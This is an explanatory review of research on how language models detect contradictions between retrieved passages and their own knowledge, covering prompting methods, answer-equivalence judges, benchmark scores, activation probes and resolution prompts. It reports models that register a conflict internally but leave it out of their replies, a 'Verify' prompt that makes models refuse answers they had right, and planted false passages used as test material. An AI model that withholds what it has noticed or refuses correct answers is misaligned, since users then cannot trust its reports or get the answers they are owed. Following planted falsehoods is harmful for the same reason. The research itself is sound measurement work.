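Real documents are longer than two sentences and rarely repeat the wording of the question. Suppose someone asks when the Golden Gate Bridge opened, and the model correctly remembers 1937. A false article might say that the first cars crossed in 1941, without ever using the word "opened". With answer-extract-compare, a model that overlooks that sentence reports no conflict.

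Suppose the article is correct and says that construction began in 1933 and the bridge opened in 1937. If the model picks out 1933, it compares that date with 1937 and raises a false alarm. Irrelevant sentences like this lower precision, whereas missing the relevant sentence lowers recall. An irrelevant sentence can also produce a correct verdict by luck. If the false article also mentions 1933, a model that extracts that date will report a conflict, and a yes-or-no score will count the report as correct.

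GPT-3.5-Turbo probably made some of its errors when extracting answers from the passage. In the two-answer task in section 4, the answer it gave from the passage did not match the inserted name in about a fifth to a quarter of cases, even with the step-by-step prompts, although some mismatches may have been formatting errors or synonyms.

Answer-extract-compare makes the model quote its evidence, which was meant to help, but it did worse than self-ask on single questions. If the main problem were missed sentences, only its recall would have dropped, but its precision was also well below self-ask's. Some of the extra false alarms may come from irrelevant sentences, and others from the order of the steps. The model answers from memory first, so it can't match the passage's wording or level of detail.

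A single document can also contain conflicting statements. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether documents support or contradict a claim. One claim was that cats can truly understand human emotions. A web page first reports research suggesting that they can, then concludes that there is no evidence that cats read our thoughts or emotions. The dataset labelled the page "support", but the model relied on the ending and chose "contradict". Either label is defensible, and the choice depends on which sentence the reader gives more weight.

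The order of the evidence also matters. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* measured how much each piece of evidence influenced a summary. In cases where several people or things shared a name, the first piece accounted for 69% of the influence on Llama 3.1 8B. After the researchers shuffled the pieces, whichever came first still accounted for 59%. If the same bias affects extraction, a model will tend to take the first answer it finds, which the break-down prompt also instructs it to do.

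Checking a whole passage sentence by sentence removes the need to select the right sentence and gives the model several chances to detect an error (section 3). With a single question, the model must again find the relevant sentence, and each irrelevant one can cause a false alarm. Splitting the passage also removes context. The second sentence of the economics passage begins "It represents an efficient allocation of resources", which is true of Pareto optimality but false of the trade balance. A model can judge this sentence only with the context that shows what "it" refers to.

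### When do two answers count as the same?

Even when the right two answers are compared, they may use different words for the same idea. The original economics passage uses "Pareto optimality" where the model's answer uses "Pareto efficiency", and a correct comparison should show no conflict.

Such pairs are normal. In Wang and colleagues' repeat test of 600 questions (section 1), most of GPT-3.5-Turbo's new answers were synonyms of its old ones. A program that treated every difference in wording as a contradiction would have flagged 452 of the 600, or 75%, even though the test only compared the model with itself. A perfect judge of synonyms would have flagged about 10%. Both percentages would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the repeat test used a high randomness setting.

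The problem also depends on the subject. Half of the 30 repeated answers in literature matched exactly, compared with 1 of 30 in linguistics, where 25 were synonyms. Literature answers are often people or titles, while linguistics answers tend to be concepts that have several names.

**String matching** is the simplest way to compare answers, and its weakness is plain from these numbers. *Exact matching* fails on variants as trivial as "the FBI" and "F.B.I.", an example from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026). A softer version counts shared words and calculates an F1 score from them, with 1 for identical answers and 0 for answers that have no word in common:

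| First answer | Second answer | Word-overlap F1 | Correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Pareto efficiency | 0.50 | Same |
| The early Polish state | Poland | 0 | Same |
| May 1937 | 1937 | 0.67 | Compatible |
| 27 May 1937 | 27 May 1973 | 0.67 | Contradictory |

The Polish pair comes from *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), which treats the two answers as identical in meaning. No cut-off can sort these four pairs correctly, because the contradictory dates score as high as the compatible dates, and both pairs of dates score higher than the synonyms.

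**An entailment model** is a classifier that takes two statements and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A developer first turns each answer into a full sentence, such as "The bridge opened in May 1937". If each sentence implies the other, the answers are equivalent. If only one implication holds, one answer is more detailed than the other. This method can distinguish answers that contradict each other from answers that only differ, which string matching cannot do. But the classifier may not treat "Pareto optimality" and "Pareto efficiency" as equivalent. The correct label also depends on whether the question allows several answers. "Acetamide goes into dyes" and "acetamide goes into plasticisers" can both be true, but a bridge has only one opening date, so two different dates contradict each other.

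**A language model as judge** can draw on more background knowledge and follow written rules. For example, the judge prompt in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) accepts alternative names for a compound and numbers that agree to one decimal place. Each model in the study judged its own answers, which the paper lists as a limitation. Self-ask and the other single-call prompts have the same weakness, because a model that mistakenly believes two terms are synonyms will also treat them as synonyms when it compares the answers.

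Judges of this kind agree with people fairly well on clear questions. In *SciEGQA* (2025), a panel of five models matched human verdicts on 184 of 200 answers. Agreement was lower on a harder task in *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026). There, a judge scored lists of five answers by how the answers grouped in meaning. Its score matched the human consensus for 66% of the lists and was within one point for 91%.

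A judge's errors may also be mostly of one kind. When *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* compared a small judge with a much larger one, their accuracy differed by only 1.4% on average, but the small model was usually stricter and rejected rewordings that were less obvious. In conflict detection, a judge that rejects a correct rewording reports a contradiction where there is none.

### Different answers that are both right

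Two answers can differ in meaning without contradicting each other, so checking whether they are equivalent is not quite enough to detect a conflict. For example, the answer to "Who is the pope?" is "Francis" for 2024 and "Leo XIV" for 2026, but a model that compares only the names will report a contradiction. That report is useful to someone checking for outdated knowledge, but not to someone looking for false documents.

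Answers that differ only in level of detail can also be mislabelled as contradictions. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* includes medical cases where one line of reasoning ends in a broad syndrome and another in the specific pathogen behind it. Clinicians had marked both diagnoses as correct. The dataset labels these cases "granularity conflict", even though it defines that category as covering compatible answers. A detector scored against these labels would lose marks for correctly reporting no contradiction.

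*ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best check of this comparison. The researchers needed questions on which a model's memory disagreed with a correct passage. They collected the model's answer five times without the passage and kept the question only if at least three answers agreed. This removed 20,219 of 52,682 questions, or 38%, so for a large share of ordinary questions the model had no stable answer to compare. Two models, GPT-4o and GLM-4-Plus, then compared the majority answer with the passage and the passage's answer. The researchers recorded a conflict only if both models found one.

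Human annotators checked 900 of these judgements and agreed with the models on 90.4%, ranging from 87.5% to 94.6% across six sets of questions. Most of the disagreements were cases the annotators had marked "Somewhat Conflict". The annotators' agreement with each other was substantial but imperfect (kappa = 0.766), so some of their disagreements with the models probably have no single right verdict.

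Huang and colleagues also reviewed 50 incorrect answers from the model they had trained, classing 24 as partial matches and attributing another 10 to annotation errors. A three-way verdict would handle partial matches better than a forced yes or no. The judge in *Judge's Verdict* (2025) can rate two answers as not aligned, partly aligned or exactly aligned. It rates each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, and averages the scores to reduce any preference for one position.

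Questions with several answers are harder still, because some pairs of answers conflict and others do not. In *Consensus or Conflict?*, Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025) built 269 questions with conflicting answers from fact-checking data on health and climate, and tested eight models. When told to point out conflicts, the models identified 72.9% of the conflicting pairs on open questions where all the answers conflicted, but only 53.3% where conflicting and compatible answers were mixed.

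Their review of incorrect responses also found the kind of error that self-ask made with the trade balance. In 13% of the incorrect responses, the model invented information to reconcile the answers. In another 17%, it merged them into a vaguer answer, for instance by averaging two numbers. The prompt for these responses did not mention conflicts, so the rates may be lower when a prompt asks the model to look for them.

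### How well do current models compare when both sides are in front of them?

If the prompt supplies both statements, the model does not have to recall anything, so a test measures only whether it can find the relevant text and compare the statements. Liu and colleagues ran such a test on 2,293 examples, 1,280 of which contain conflicts. Each example has one claim and several documents. The model labels each document separately as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and a rule then reports a conflict if at least one document supports the claim and at least one contradicts it.

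| Test set | Type of conflict | F1: Gemini 3.5 Flash | F1: GPT-5.4 mini | F1: Claude Haiku 4.5 | False alarms on clean cases, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContraQA | Edited passages | 0.951 | 0.898 | 0.941 | 0%, 0.3%, 0% |
| MacNoise-NQ | Planted wrong answers | 0.917 | 0.901 | 0.853 | 4%, 10%, 14% |
| MacNoise-TQA | Planted wrong answers | 0.944 | 0.927 | 0.911 | 6%, 9%, 14% |
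| AmbigDocs | Different things with one name | 0.914 | 0.947 | 0.944 | 0%, 2%, 0% |
| ConflictingQA | Web pages on disputed questions | 0.949 | 0.972 | 0.957 | 16%, 14%, 29% |
| All | | 0.939 | 0.933 | 0.937 | 2%, 4%, 5% |

These scores are far above the 0.621 that self-ask achieved with GPT-3.5-Turbo on single questions, and above the 0.72 that a program would get here by always reporting a conflict. All three models are smaller and cheaper than their makers' best.

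The last test set deserves more caution. It has some of the highest F1 scores and the highest false-alarm rates, because 355 of its 434 examples contain a conflict. Always answering "yes" would give an F1 score of 0.90. It is also the only set built from real web pages on disputed questions. A clean case in the other four has one supporting document and two documents taken from unrelated questions, which are easy to dismiss. Real search results are usually on the right topic, so this set's 14% to 29% range is the better guide to false alarms in practice, although it is based on only 79 clean cases.

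Liu and colleagues examined 50 of Gemini's roughly 150 errors. They attributed 28 to wrong or outdated labels, 11 to documents that contradict themselves, 6 to faulty inference by the model and 5 to confusion over which person or thing a document was about. If the sample is typical, about 66 of the 150 errors were real mistakes, or 3% of the 2,293 examples. The true number could be higher, since nobody checked for bad labels among the verdicts counted as correct.

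One of the inference errors involved a crude automatic substitution. A program had replaced the name of Poole Harbour with that of a British sprinter, so the document said that Brownsea Island "lies in Christine Ohuruogu opposite the town of Poole". Gemini classified this as supporting the claim that the island is in Poole Harbour. It probably ignored the wrong name and used the obvious meaning, which would be reasonable for a typing error but counts as a missed conflict under the test's rules.

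Results are weaker when the contradiction is spread over several statements. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* calls a conflict *explicit* if a reader can find it with at most one step of inference, and *implicit* if finding it takes at least two steps across different pieces of evidence. For example, two articles that state opposite positions conflict explicitly, while two news reports that describe the same event with different facts and emphasis may conflict only implicitly.

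The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell from Llama 3.1 8B's internal activations whether the evidence in its prompt conflicted. They scored the classifiers by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC was high throughout the model for opposing positions but near chance for the news reports. Logical puzzles showed a smaller gap in the same direction.

The explicit and implicit examples come from different datasets, so their scores are not strictly comparable. The researchers also made most of the non-conflicting versions by removing evidence, so a classifier could partly succeed by detecting shorter prompts. This length clue might inflate the high scores, but it makes the near-chance result more striking, because even that clue did not help.

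The difficulty of a conflict depends on more than the number of steps. About 94% of the dataset's conflicts over time are implicit, compared with 25% of its conflicts between lines of reasoning. Yet the best model chose the right answer in 68% of the time conflicts and only 44% of the reasoning conflicts. These figures measure how often a model resolved a conflict, not how often it detected one. Still, they suggest that a score near 0.94 on direct comparisons will not carry over to a document that contradicts the model only by implication.

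### Which step limits the prompts?

The published scores don't show how many of GPT-3.5-Turbo's missed conflicts each of the three steps caused, but an additional experiment suggests that missing knowledge was not the main problem on whole passages. Wang and colleagues trained the model further on detection examples from political science and tested it on geology. Its F1 rose to 0.953, from 0.802 with the best prompt. The training could hardly have taught it geology, so it must have learned to use what it already knew better, or to recognise the odd phrasing that substitution leaves behind. On single questions, the same kind of training raised F1 only from 0.621 to 0.745. The doubtful labels described in section 1 explain part of the shortfall.

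Comparing two explicit statements no longer seems to be the main obstacle for current models. The three models in the *ConflictScore* test found 90% to 92% of the conflicts, which required labeling both a supporting and a contradicting document correctly. The memory step varies much more, as section 4 showed. The best recent models rarely copy crude falsehoods, so extraction and comparison could well cause more of the misses for those errors. Plausible articles sway even GPT-5.2 much more often, and better comparison cannot make up for that.

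False alarms are likely to come from answers that differ in wording, date or detail, and better recall will not remove them. A developer can reduce them by telling the model what counts as a contradiction and by allowing a verdict of "partly".

These conclusions combine results from different models and tests, and the newer studies ran each comparison in a separate call. A model that has to recall, extract and compare within one response may do worse at each step. A direct test would give the model the correct closed-book answer on its own, then the relevant sentence on its own, then both. The step whose correct result most improves recall of contradictions is the one that limits the prompt.

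## Do models notice contradictions that they do not report?

A model that reports no conflict may have failed to connect the passage with what it knows. Or it may have made the connection but left it out of its reply, in which case a better prompt or training could get it to report the conflict. Both cases produce the same yes-or-no verdict, so researchers have looked at the reasoning a model writes before its answer and at the numbers it computes internally.

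### When nobody asks about a conflict

Luo and colleagues used false documents about facts that every model in their study knew (section 1). In their first experiment, each prompt contained a document followed by a multiple-choice question, with no hint of a conflict. The model had to justify its answer in two to four sentences and then give a letter. They took five responses per item from each of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the justification and the reasoning trace separately. It counted a conflict as flagged only if the text explicitly pointed out a tension with the document's central claim.

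Every prompt contained a conflict, and about a third of the responses flagged it. GPT-5.4 did so much more often than the other four models. This share is not comparable with the recall figures in section 3, because the prompts in that section told the model to look for a conflict.

Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning than in their justifications, so they noticed some contradictions that they did not report. Claude flagged far more conflicts in its justifications than in its reasoning. A reasoning trace that doesn't mention a conflict is weak evidence that the model noticed nothing, because some companies return only a summary of the reasoning and a model may work out the conflict while it writes the justification.

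Responses that flagged the conflict were much more likely to keep the correct answer. Luo and colleagues call the most common failure "silent adoption", in which the model follows the document and, in their description, never registers a conflict. But they sorted these responses by the justification alone, so the model's reasoning may have mentioned the conflict in some of them. Gemini and Qwen also flagged the conflict but still gave the document's answer in a fair number of cases, which a detection test would count as successes.

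In a second experiment, the models had to use the false document for a task. One document describes a man with a stab wound to the chest. The correct next step is to drain fluid from around the heart, but the document recommends draining the space around the lungs. The user asks for help either with personal study notes or with an emergency department's resuscitation protocol. The models detected conflicts at about the same rate for both kinds of task.

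The plausibility of the document mattered much more. The five models rated each document from 0 (impossible) to 3 (already true), and the researchers rounded the average. Models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. When the average rounded to 3, at least three of the five models had judged that the false document agreed with established knowledge, even though all five usually answered the underlying question correctly without it. The models probably left many of these documents unflagged because they did not notice the conflict.

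Asking directly can also miss a conflict that would otherwise appear in the model's output. Luo and colleagues saw cases where a model rated a document fully plausible, then wrote objections to it when prompted to act on it. A model's "no" to a detection prompt may therefore not reliably predict what it writes during a real task.

### Reading a conflict from the model's activations

A model may also hold information about a conflict that it never writes down. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations from one of the model's layers (section 4). It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

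P(conflict | **h**) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + *b*))

Here **h** is the list of activations at one layer, **w** is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts only **w** and *b*, not the language model. If the probe then gives correct verdicts on new prompts, the activations at that layer must contain information that separates conflicts from other cases.

In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) gave Llama3-8B, a small open-weight model, questions with passages that either supported or contradicted its closed-book answer. They asked only for an answer. They then used a probe to classify whether the passage contradicted the closed-book answer, based on the model's activations just before it wrote its first word. The probe's accuracy was no better than chance in the early layers, began to rise at around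 the 8th of the model's 32 layers, and peaked at about 90% in the 14th.

A second probe predicted whether the model would answer from the passage or from memory when the two conflicted. Its performance peaked later, in the 16th layer. Minder and colleagues found their switch between passage and memory (section 4) at about the same depth in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. This order suggests that the model detects a mismatch before it selects a source, although two accuracy curves cannot prove that one step leads to the other.

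Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) found in a follow-up, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, that the conflict signal also peaks in the middle layers of Llama2-7B and Gemma2-9B. Their results also show that little of this signal reaches the output. On conflicting passages from NQSwap, the dataset behind the 90% result, Llama3-8B gave the answer from its memory only about 27% of the time. The model had not been asked to favour its memory or to report conflicts, so this is not an error rate, but someone reading only its answers would have seen no sign of most of the contradictions.

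Probes could give a minimum for the number of conflicts that a model notices but doesn't report. Suppose a probe detects 90 of 100 conflicts and the model reports 50. Then at least 40 conflicts left a signal in the activations that the model did not report. This comparison requires both figures for the same model and passages, but Zhao and colleagues did not give Llama3-8B a detection prompt.

Another possibility is that their probe learned to detect edited text rather than conflict. NQSwap replaces names in real text, and a replacement can fit its sentence badly. Making the same replacements in passages about invented people would test this, because the model knows nothing about them and there is no conflict to find. If the probe still indicated a conflict, it would be detecting the editing.

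### Does the signal carry over to a new kind of task?

If models represent conflict in a general way, a probe trained on one subject should work on another. *That's Deprecated!* tested this on Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Its factual prompts contain statements about capital cities and Olympic champions. Its programming prompts falsely claim that Python has dropped or replaced a function or operator that the model used in its own solution. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes in some layers of the largest model, counting from layer 0:

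| Layer | Trained and tested on facts | Trained and tested on code | Trained on facts, tested on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.4% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 69.4% | 96.1% | 50.0% |
| 18 | 96.7% | 100% | 56.5% |
| 19 | 97.3% | 100% | 63.1% |
| 20 | 97.5% | 100% | **80.7%** |
| 21 | 97.7% | 100% | 72.7% |
| 22 | 98.2% | 100% | 50.0% |
| 31 | 99.4% | 100% | 50.0% |

The probes were nearly perfect on the kind of task they were trained on. A probe trained on facts did no better than chance on code, except in a short run of layers around layer 20. A developer would need labelled programming examples to identify those layers.

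Many scores are exactly 50% because half of the programming statements are conflicts, and a probe that gives every case the same verdict gets half of them right. Such a probe might still assign higher probabilities to conflicts than to clean cases but have its cut-off in the wrong place. AUC would show whether it does, because it doesn't depend on a cut-off. In one layer of the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell to 28%, which is so far below chance that reversing every verdict would make the probe right 72% of the time. So some information carries over, but the probe needs adjustment to use it.

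The near-perfect scores on code may overstate what the probes detect. In the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on code had reached 99% by layer 3. Layer 3 seems too early for the model to have recalled how a function works and compared this with the claim. The probe may simply recognise phrases such as "has been deprecated and removed". Accuracy on facts rose much more gradually.

It is also unclear what these probes were trained to predict. *That's Deprecated!* describes the label as the source the model relied on, but its appendix counts conflicting and true statements. About 67% of the factual statements are conflicts, and the probes at layer 0 scored between 66% and 67%, which is what always answering "conflict" would achieve. The results therefore look like conflict detection, as the appendix suggests, rather than prediction of the source.

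A signal that a probe can read may still have little effect on what the model writes. *That's Deprecated!* also tried to make the models switch sources by pushing their activations along the probe's direction. Averaged over both directions of switching, this worked in at most 23% of cases on any task.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports better transfer. Its probe is trained on MQuAKE, a dataset for testing changes to a model's stored facts, which pairs original facts with altered ones. When the probe is applied to retrieved text, GPT-4o first splits the text into self-contained statements, and a filter keeps those most relevant to the question. The model then processes each statement, and the probe predicts whether the statement conflicts with the model's memory. According to the paper, the probe remains accurate on retrieved text. But MQuAKE and the split text both consist of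 short factual statements, so they differ much less than capital cities and Python do.

The splitting resembles break-down prompting, except that the verdict comes from the model's activations instead of its words. Splitting matters because irrelevant text made conflicting and agreeing statements harder to tell apart. A probe applied to a whole web page at once may therefore do much worse than one tested on single sentences.

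### A probe that detects errors in the output

The highest scores on long responses come from models that read both images and text. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 93.2% to 98.8% for linear probes on three such models. The signal was strongest in the middle-to-late layers, around layer 20 of 28 in two models and layer 39 of 40 in the third.

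These probes detect when a model is writing something false under the influence of the prompt, which is closer to predicting the source it follows than to detecting whether it has noticed a conflict. Tang and colleagues set the prompt against the model's knowledge by adding a list of wrong answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. They asked the model whether these were the reasons and told it to answer from its own knowledge if they were not. GPT-5 then checked every claim in the response and marked a conflict wherever the model had accepted a false assumption from the prompt. If the model recognised the wrong answers and correctly rejected them, its claims would count as "supported".

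The high scores also depend on knowing where each claim begins and ends. GPT-5 marked out the claims, and the researchers scored each one by the highest probability the probe gave to any of its tokens. On individual tokens, the probe missed 46.6% of those in conflicting claims and wrongly flagged 11.3% of the rest. If 50 of every 1,000 tokens belong to conflicting claims, close to the average in this study, the probe would correctly flag about 27 of them and wrongly flag about 107 others. A developer would need some way of combining the flags to detect conflicts in real time with this probe.

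### What training adds

If a model has the knowledge but fails to report the conflict, training it to report conflicts should help even on subjects the training didn't cover. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on political science and tested it on geology (section 5). The training helped, with F1 reaching 0.953 on whole passages and 0.745 on single questions.

On whole passages, the trained model had a precision of 0.977 and a recall of 0.930. At those rates, it would catch 465 of 500 conflicts and raise 11 false alarms, while the four-step prompt caught 364 and raised 44 across all subjects. This is the best evidence that GPT-3.5-Turbo had the knowledge to detect most of the conflicts it missed.

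The evidence would be stronger if the test had used a different kind of error. The same procedure created the conflicts in both subject areas, with a similar mix of swapped details and swapped subjects. Part of the gain may therefore come from recognising traces of a swap, as with the 2024 probe. Testing the trained model on mistakes people made in real documents would show how much of the gain remains.

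On single questions, training mostly changed which errors the model made. Wang and colleagues report that recall was higher than precision after training. Since F1 lies between the two, recall must have been above the F1 score of 0.745 and precision below it. If a quarter of the cases were conflicts, as section 3 assumed, the trained model would catch at least 186 of 250 conflicts, while self-ask, the best prompt on this task, would catch 119. But the trained model would also raise more than 60 false alarms, compared with 13 for self-ask.

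Its share of correct verdicts would be less than two percentage points higher than self-ask's, and might be lower. Training could overcome the model's tendency to answer "no conflict", but it did not make the model much better at telling conflicts from non-conflicts when only one detail mattered.

### A trained detector that compares documents

*ConflictRAG* reports an F1 of 0.887 for a trained detector, but this score cannot be ranked against those of the prompts because the detector looks for contradictions *between documents*. It converts each document, together with the question, into a list of 384 numbers that represent its meaning. A small neural network then compares two such lists and predicts whether the documents conflict. When the network's confidence is below 0.7, a language model decides instead.

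The small network settles 73% of the pairs alone, which cuts the cost by 62% compared with sending every pair to the language model. Accuracy falls from 95.1% to 90.8%. The detector's F1 was lower on naturally ambiguous questions, at 0.834, than on conflicts inserted by GPT-4o. The detector has no access to the language model's own knowledge, so it cannot detect a falsehood that all the retrieved documents repeat.

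*ConflictRAG* handles conflicts with the model's memory separately and without a trained classifier. The model answers the question once without documents and once with them, and another prompt compares the two answers. On 100 samples, this method had an accuracy of 81%, a precision of 84% and a recall of 77%. These figures are consistent with a sample containing roughly 50 conflicts, in which the method found 38 or 39 of them and produced about 7 false positives. With so few samples, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is about 73% to 89%.

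Keeping the closed-book answer in a separate call prevents the copying described in section 4, but comparing it with the model's second answer only shows whether the documents changed the answer, and a document can contradict an answer without changing it. If the model answers 1937, then reads a document that gives 1941, disregards it and answers 1937 again, the two answers agree and the user never learns that the document contradicted them.

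## Does looking for contradictions lead to better answers?

A correctly detected contradiction shows that the passage conflicts with the model's memory, but not which one is right. The system still has to follow the passage, keep its own answer, refuse to answer, or show both answers. If it uses a bad rule to choose, even a perfect detector leads to bad answers. A model that always answers from memory can be correct despite a false passage, without detecting anything. Detection and answer accuracy therefore need to be measured separately.

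The five-step prompt in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* is a good example. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on altered passages by 15.1 points, but lowered it on original passages by 17.7 (section 4). If *w* is the share of passages that are wrong, the prompt improves accuracy overall only when

15.1*w* > 17.7(1 − *w*)

This works out to *w* > 0.54, so more than half of the passages would have to be wrong. According to Augenstein, conflicts are rare in retrieved text, so the share of wrong passages is probably far lower in most systems.

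The gains also came almost entirely from two kinds of error. Accuracy rose from 58.4% to 88.0% on swapped names and from 56.0% to 83.2% on logical contradictions, but by less than three points on changed dates and distracting evidence. The check helped most when the passage stated a common misconception, raising accuracy from 15.0% to 62.0% on 500 such questions.

### Splitting a comparison into smaller ones

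Huo and colleagues tested their method, Micro-Act, on multiple-choice questions whose passages support a wrong option. They drew 3,000 questions from ConflictBank, which covers misinformation, conflicts over time and conflicts over meaning, and 2,000 from a collection called KRE. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Prompt | GPT-4o, ConflictBank | GPT-4o, KRE | GPT-4o-mini, ConflictBank | GPT-4o-mini, KRE |
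|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 5.40 | 43.80 | 2.77 | 31.10 |
| Chain of thought | 6.43 | 44.35 | 3.00 | 36.50 |
| Self-ask | 3.13 | 41.45 | 2.57 | 24.90 |
| Comparative | 11.70 | 33.95 | 2.10 | 23.85 |
| GKP | 15.40 | 55.30 | 17.53 | 44.45 |
| Micro-Act | 22.30 | 59.50 | 26.93 | 51.10 |

The original self-ask, which differs from the version by Wang and colleagues (section 2), did worse than the direct question in all four columns. "Comparative", which adapts their two-answer prompt, helped GPT-4o on ConflictBank but hurt in the other three columns, so writing down both answers did not reliably lead to the right choice.

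The two best prompts, GKP and Micro-Act, also warn the model that the evidence may conflict with its knowledge. The direct question and chain of thought do not, so some of the lead may come from this warning. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, a plain instruction to override the passage when it contradicts established facts produced 10.5 of the 15.1 points that the five steps gained.

Micro-Act compares the reasoning behind the two answers and splits any comparison that looks too complicated (section 2). For example, one question is what position Paul Eugène Gillon "currently or formerly" holds. The passage describes an appointment in Norway in 2010, and the model's answer from memory describes a recently appointed French politician. The model splits this comparison into one about the date and one about the country.

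In practice, the limit of eight turns guarantees that the splitting stops, but Huo and colleagues' argument that it must stop is flawed. They give the text a complexity score *C*ₜ after turn *t* and have the model split only while *C*ₜ is above a threshold *τ*. They conclude that the score must eventually reach *τ* because each split lowers it. But a score can keep falling without reaching the threshold, just as the sequence 1.5, 1.25, 1.125, … falls at every step and never reaches 1.

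To find out which parts matter, they removed one kind of action at a time. These are the percentages of correct answers on ConflictBank, probably with GPT-4o-mini, judging by the scores:

| Version | Misinformation | Time | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Micro-Act | 26.1 | 27.9 | 24.9 |
| Without collecting knowledge and reasoning | 18.4 | 18.5 | 15.7 |
| Without testing statements for conflict | 13.8 | 15.2 | 13.3 |
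| Without splitting | 4.2 | 4.5 | 0.8 |

Splitting appears to matter far more than the conflict test itself, but it is hard to see why the version without splitting should do so much worse than GKP, which scored 17.53% with GPT-4o-mini. Both collect the model's knowledge and compare it with the passage in much the same way. The printed prompt leads the model towards a decision about splitting, so removing that option may have disrupted the rest of the procedure.

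Even the full Micro-Act method got about three quarters of the ConflictBank questions wrong. In a sample of 1,000 examples, Huo and colleagues attributed 63% of the errors to complicated text, which typically led the model to say it could not determine the answer. In the other 37%, the model followed the passage despite its own conflicting knowledge. They suggest that in these cases Micro-Act often finds the conflict but resolves it incorrectly. A detection test would count finding the conflict as a success.

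On questions without a conflict, GPT-4o-mini did well with the direct question and chain of thought, but both methods lost 70% to 95% of their accuracy when conflicts appeared. Generated-knowledge prompting handled conflicts better but was less accurate without them, perhaps because its prompt encourages the model to look for a dispute where there is none. Micro-Act lost less than 2% compared with the direct question when there was no conflict.

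### Explaining a contradiction away

A model can also identify both claims but fail to choose between them because it finds a way for both to be true. Huo and colleagues call this *over-rationalization*. GPT-3.5-Turbo did this with the trade balance in section 5. In a sample of 600 ConflictBank questions, it was more common in conflicts over time and meaning than in misinformation, and more common with GKP than with Micro-Act. GPT-4o also split its comparisons more often in conflicts over time (1.6 splits per question) and meaning (1.5) than in misinformation (0.8).

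The researchers report that more capable models over-rationalize more, and use this to explain why GPT-4o scored lower than GPT-4o-mini with GKP on ConflictBank. The table gives this explanation little support. GPT-4o also scored lower with Micro-Act, which should reduce over-rationalization, and it beat GPT-4o-mini by 11 points with GKP on KRE.

Sometimes both claims are true, so a prompt that always reports a conflict would be wrong too. In the Gillon example, Micro-Act rejected the 2010 appointment partly because someone appointed that long ago was less likely to still be in office. That is a poor reason, since the question also covers former positions. Micro-Act still chose the right option, so the test counted its reasoning as a success.

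In *Debate-of-Thoughts*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) have one model form competing hypotheses, argue for and against each, and then judge the arguments on evidence and logical consistency. They report better results than earlier methods on several sets of conflicts.

### Checking the passage and ranking the sources

An instruction to check a passage often comes with a rule about which source to follow. Lai and Huang set out to separate the instruction from the rule. For each of their questions about news events, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a true passage, a false one and one that did not contain the answer. They also asked every model each question without a passage to find out what it already knew. The questions include 1,827 about events from before the training cutoffs of the five models tested on them and 1,802 about later events.

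Their main prompts combine checking and ranking in different ways:

| Prompt | Which source wins? | What does the model check? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Its own knowledge | Nothing |
| Passage-first | The passage | Nothing |
| Verify | The passage | Whether the passage is sufficient, relevant and consistent; if not, it declines to answer |
| Soft | Mostly its own knowledge | Weighs the two sources |
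| Knowledge-Anchor | Its own knowledge | Answers first, then compares |
| Adversarial-Aware | Its own knowledge | Nothing, but the prompt warns that the passage may be deliberately misleading |

Section 3 gave the results of Verify on later events, where it helped some models and hurt one. On events from before the cutoff, it made all five models worse. The starred column is calculated from separate figures for known and unknown questions:

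| Model | False answers adopted: Baseline | Verify | Adversarial-Aware* | Correct with a true passage: Baseline | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 22% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 25% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 53% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 64% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 66% | 84.2% | 65.8% |

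One question was whom Joe Biden nominated as health secretary in December 2020. o4-mini correctly named Xavier Becerra without a passage and again under Baseline with a false passage, but under Verify it gave the planted name, Julian Castro.

Verify is a poor defence against false passages because a well-written one can pass its check for sufficiency, relevance and consistency. The prompt lets the model use its own knowledge only to detect "obvious contradictions or unsupported claims". With Verify, GPT-5.1's adoption of false answers rose by 37.3 points on questions it could answer without a passage and by 13.9 points on the others. With true passages, the model became too cautious, and 536 of the 550 correct answers it lost became refusals.

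Lai and Huang compared four of the prompts on the 902 most recent questions. All five models adopted more false answers with Passage-first than with Baseline, by 1.9 to 15.1 points. Verify, which keeps the same ranking but adds a check, reduced adoption by 1.8 to 17.5 points compared with Passage-first. The check therefore seems to help, while ranking the passage first does harm, and Verify's net effect depends on which effect is larger. The prompts also differ in wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate either effect exactly.

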